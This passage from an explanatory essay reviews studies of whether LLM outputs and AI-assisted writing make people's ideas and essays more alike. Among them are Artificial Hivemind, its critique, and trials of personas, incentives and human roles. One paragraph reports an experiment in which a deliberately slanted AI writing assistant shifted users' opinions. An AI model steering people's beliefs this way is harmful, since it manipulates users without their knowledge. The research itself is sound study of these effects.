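Kosch and colleagues say the Santa Clara experiment showed that each user "feels more productive", but it didn't. People produced more ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards, but they didn't rate it significantly higher. A user could well feel more productive while the group's range of ideas shrinks, but the experiment shows only that people can produce more ideas while that happens.

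The distinction also matters for Chayka's claim that outsourcing our thinking "makes us more average". If ChatGPT had narrowed each person's thinking, that person's own ideas should have been more alike, but they weren't. Anderson and colleagues therefore attributed the convergence to the model offering similar ideas to different people. Changing what the model offers might fix that.

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, tried this with short stories. They built on a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which AI plot ideas made individual stories more creative but 9% to 11% more similar to one another. All the plots in that experiment came from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman instead had an LLM invent ten personas, such as a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean, and generate 30 plots in the voice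 of each. People who wrote from these plots produced stories as varied as those of people without AI help.

The plots were also more varied. On a scale where 100 means identical, plots from different personas scored 83 for similarity, against 91 for plots from the single prompt. Some of that gap may be due to a change of model, because Wan and Kalman used GPT-4o for the personas and the older GPT-4 for the comparison. They also supplied the personas themselves, whereas most of the Santa Clara participants, who were free to write their own prompts, pasted in the question unchanged.

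## Does later research show AI making people write and think alike?

Chayka's first premise, that LLMs are "a technology of averages", is wrong if read literally. An LLM learns to give every possible next word a probability, not to average its training texts. A program then draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Suppose 60 of 100 people would defend philanthropy in an essay and 40 would criticize it. A model that reproduced this spread would write about 40 critical essays in every 100, while one that always gave the most common answer would write none. A model that averaged the 100 views would write essays mildly in favor, which perhaps none of the 100 people would have written.

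Sampling, the step in which the program draws each word, can shift a model's output from a range of answers toward the most likely one. Developers adjust sampling with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to 1. If the choice between the two essays depended on a single word, 60 to 40 would become about 69 to 31, and at temperatures near zero the critical essays would disappear. Post-training, the stage after basic training in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people or other models rate highly, can have the same effect. If raters slightly prefer the favorable essay, a model trained on their ratings may write it nearly every time.

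### How alike are the models' answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, repeating each request 50 times per model. They set the temperature to 1 and compared the answers using similarity scores. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote word for word the same motto for a self-help page. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to form only two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers.

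Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found this evidence weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues had compared the similarity of answers to the same request with that of answers to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two descriptions of the same phone case will score far higher, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues picked out pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, so a high score doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Jiang and colleagues' paper now describes the unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

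The finding that metaphors for time fell into two groups didn't hold up, but the corrected result is still little evidence that models are diverse. In the responses from 43 models that the original team shared, 90.2% of the metaphors involved a river. The other metaphors were each rare, including weaving at 3.3%. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which made it an unusually favorable example for the original team.

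Neither team asked people to answer the same requests. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared opinion essays by people and LLMs on the same questions. They took 195 debates from a New York Times series in which several invited writers answered one question, and gave the questions to LLMs from five companies. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the LLMs'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models wrote that people should keep up basic hygiene but give up on total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made roughly that argument, while others wrote about advertising or religious purification.

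The gap is probably exaggerated, because editors of a debate page have good reason to invite people who disagree, and because Kim and colleagues reduced each model's essays to one representative argument, which leaves out its rarer ones. Still, 3.4% is very low. When the researchers asked each model for a varied set of essays, the figure rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. Even then, a typical model covered only about half of the arguments the human writers made.

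### Where does the sameness come from?

Researchers have usually blamed post-training for the similarity of AI answers. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this by comparing the answers of four openly available models after each stage of post-training. The first stage, instruction tuning, trains a model on examples of requests and good answers. Only the later stages reward answers that people prefer or that prove correct. After instruction tuning alone, most of the requests from *Artificial Hivemind* already produced answers with an average similarity above 0.7, and the later stages raised it only modestly. Rewarding the answers people prefer therefore can't be the main cause of the similarity in these models.

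Fortier and colleagues then tested base models, which have had no post-training and simply continue a text. When they gave Llama 3.1 the opening of a metaphor about time, its completions varied widely and included comparisons to a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same opening, as a chatbot might, 87% of Llama's completions compared time to a river. With the same phrase added, 85% of completions from another base model, OLMo 3, compared time to a thief.

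They also tried to teach Llama new metaphors. After they included one example comparing time to a sandwich in its instruction tuning, the model was still more likely to compare time to a river. It adopted an implausible metaphor only after they had repeated it five to seven times. Instruction tuning seems to bring out and strengthen preferences a model already has, at least for metaphors on the five topics they tested. They don't know how a model acquires these preferences, since the frequency of a phrase in the training text isn't enough to predict them.

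This is more favorable to Chayka than the usual account. He attributed clichés to patterns in enormous amounts of data, and Fortier and colleagues' results suggest that he was at least partly right, though "favorites" would have been a better word than "averages". The difference matters in practice because these models can produce rarer answers under a different prompt, which a model that had learned only an average could not do. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

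Chayka remarks that a model may repeat itself once its context window fills, but this explains less of the similarity in these experiments. The answers came from short, separate requests, which leave the window nearly empty, so different users can get similar answers from their first message. The experiments didn't test long conversations, where a full window may well make a model repeat itself to one user.

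### What happens when people write with the models?

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 100 native English speakers in the United States. Everyone wrote an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers assigned 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly, to generate less than 40% of their text, and some refused to let it write anything.

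Compared with the unaided essays, the heavy users' essays had about half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. They also relied more on statistics and expert opinion. When the researchers mapped the essays by meaning, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from the unaided ones, while the light users' essays were spread out much like the unaided ones. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

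Essays by heavy AI users were also more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without AI. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms, so 20 neutral essays in 100 would become about 34. This shift toward neutrality is the closest finding in this research to real averaging, and the models are a plausible source of it. In Kim and colleagues' debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the LLMs' essays.

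However, the researchers randomized only access to AI, and people chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. The team also had another LLM judge each position from the essay, so a neutral rating doesn't show that the writer had become neutral.

AI can have these effects even when people write the draft themselves and ask it only to tidy the text. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. When the students revised their own drafts, the meaning shifted slightly and in various directions. Three LLMs changed the meaning more, and all in much the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent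 cons". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

Some kinds of convergence are welcome, though. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) ran 1,375 student essays through GPT-5 mini with three instructions and had GPT-5 score the results. The variance in scores for cohesion, or how well the parts of an essay connect, fell by 68% to 78%. With a simple request to improve the essay, the least cohesive third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, and the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12.

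Other scores became more varied than before, including those for how many viewpoints an essay included and how well it combined them. Depth of argument became more uniform when the instruction was just to improve the essay, but more varied when it asked for a stronger structure and counterarguments. The paper calls this diversification, but the viewpoint score doesn't measure what the viewpoints are, so essays could include different numbers of viewpoints and still draw them all from the same short list. No students used AI in this experiment, so it can't answer the question in the paper's title.

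### Do people's opinions change, and does the effect last?

Naaman, who told Chayka that suggestions change people's thoughts, had already helped test that claim. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch, Naaman and others, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an AI assistant the researchers had set up to favor one side. In a survey afterward, the writers' own opinions leaned toward that side. Kim and colleagues cite this work as evidence that LLMs can measurably shift beliefs.

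This experiment is better evidence for the claim in Chayka's title than anything in his column. If millions of people used an assistant with the same slant, their opinions could well converge. But the researchers biased this assistant on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how far an ordinary chatbot would shift people's opinions, or whether it would shift them all in the same direction.

There is less evidence on whether the effect lasts. None of the 2026 writing trials described here took the chatbot away and had people write again, so they add nothing to the weak evidence from the nine former ChatGPT users in the MIT experiment. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) did test people after taking AI away, but on mathematics problems. People who had worked with an AI tutor that gave hints later solved about 59% of similar problems on their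 own, compared with 42% for people who had had no help. This counts against the idea that AI help always leaves people less able to think for themselves. It can't show whether AI makes people think alike, because each problem had one right answer and good students should agree on it.

### What brings variety back?

Kumar and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 247 people each wrote two short essays with no AI assistant, one assistant or two. The single assistant was either Claude or ChatGPT, and the pair was both, in different roles. For an argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments while the other looked at logic and evidence. The average similarity of the writers' ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

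Using two assistants therefore removed about 85% of the increase, but the increase was small. The difference between one assistant and two was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). The experiment can't separate the effect of a second model from the effect of dividing up the work. Writers with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often.

Wan and Kalman used ten AI personas to vary their story plots, which seems to have worked even better. Stories scored 90.6 out of 100 for similarity without AI, 90.1 when writers could see one plot and 90.2 when they could see up to five. But the experiment had only 97 stories and, by their own calculation, a 55% chance of detecting an effect the size they observed, so it could easily have missed a modest loss of variety.

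In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) varied the writers' incentives, not the chatbot. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini. The researchers also promised half of the writers a bonus for standing out from the rest and the other half one for good technique.

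Among people with AI, the originality bonus made the pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The stories mostly moved in the same direction, but the change was not statistically significant. Writing done with AI did not become as varied as writing done alone in either trial. Those who did diversify mostly kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text. The median share of AI text in the pitches was 67% with the originality bonus and 87% with the technique bonus.

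People changed the chatbot's drafts even when they had no reason to be original. By the embedding measures, its first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts. Studies that look only at AI output therefore overstate how alike people's finished writing will be. Practice with chatbots didn't seem to make people copy less, since in the story trial those who copied most also reported more experience with AI.

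The stage at which a person gets involved also matters. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) set up chains in which one contributor planned a story, another drafted it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Some chains used only people and some used only GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. In the rest, people took one role and AI did everything else. The table shows how varied the stories were, measured as one minus their average similarity.

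| Who worked on the story | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People in every role | 0.53 |
| People revised, AI did the rest | 0.40 |
| A person planned, AI did the rest | 0.36 |
| A person wrote the draft, AI did the rest | 0.28 |
| People reviewed, AI did the rest | 0.21 |
| AI in every role | 0.19 |

Starting from a human plan restored roughly half of the variety lost in the all-AI chains, and human revision restored somewhat more. Readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7). Stories that people revised scored 4.54, while stories that AI wrote from human plans scored close to the all-AI ones. Human drafts were at first almost as varied as the stories AI wrote from human plans, but they lost much more of that variety as AI revised them.

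Kreminski, who described the "curationist mode" to Chayka, co-wrote the paper. The reviewer's role is closest to that mode, because a reviewer comments on the AI's writing without writing any of the story. It was also the only role in which people did not significantly affect how varied the stories were.
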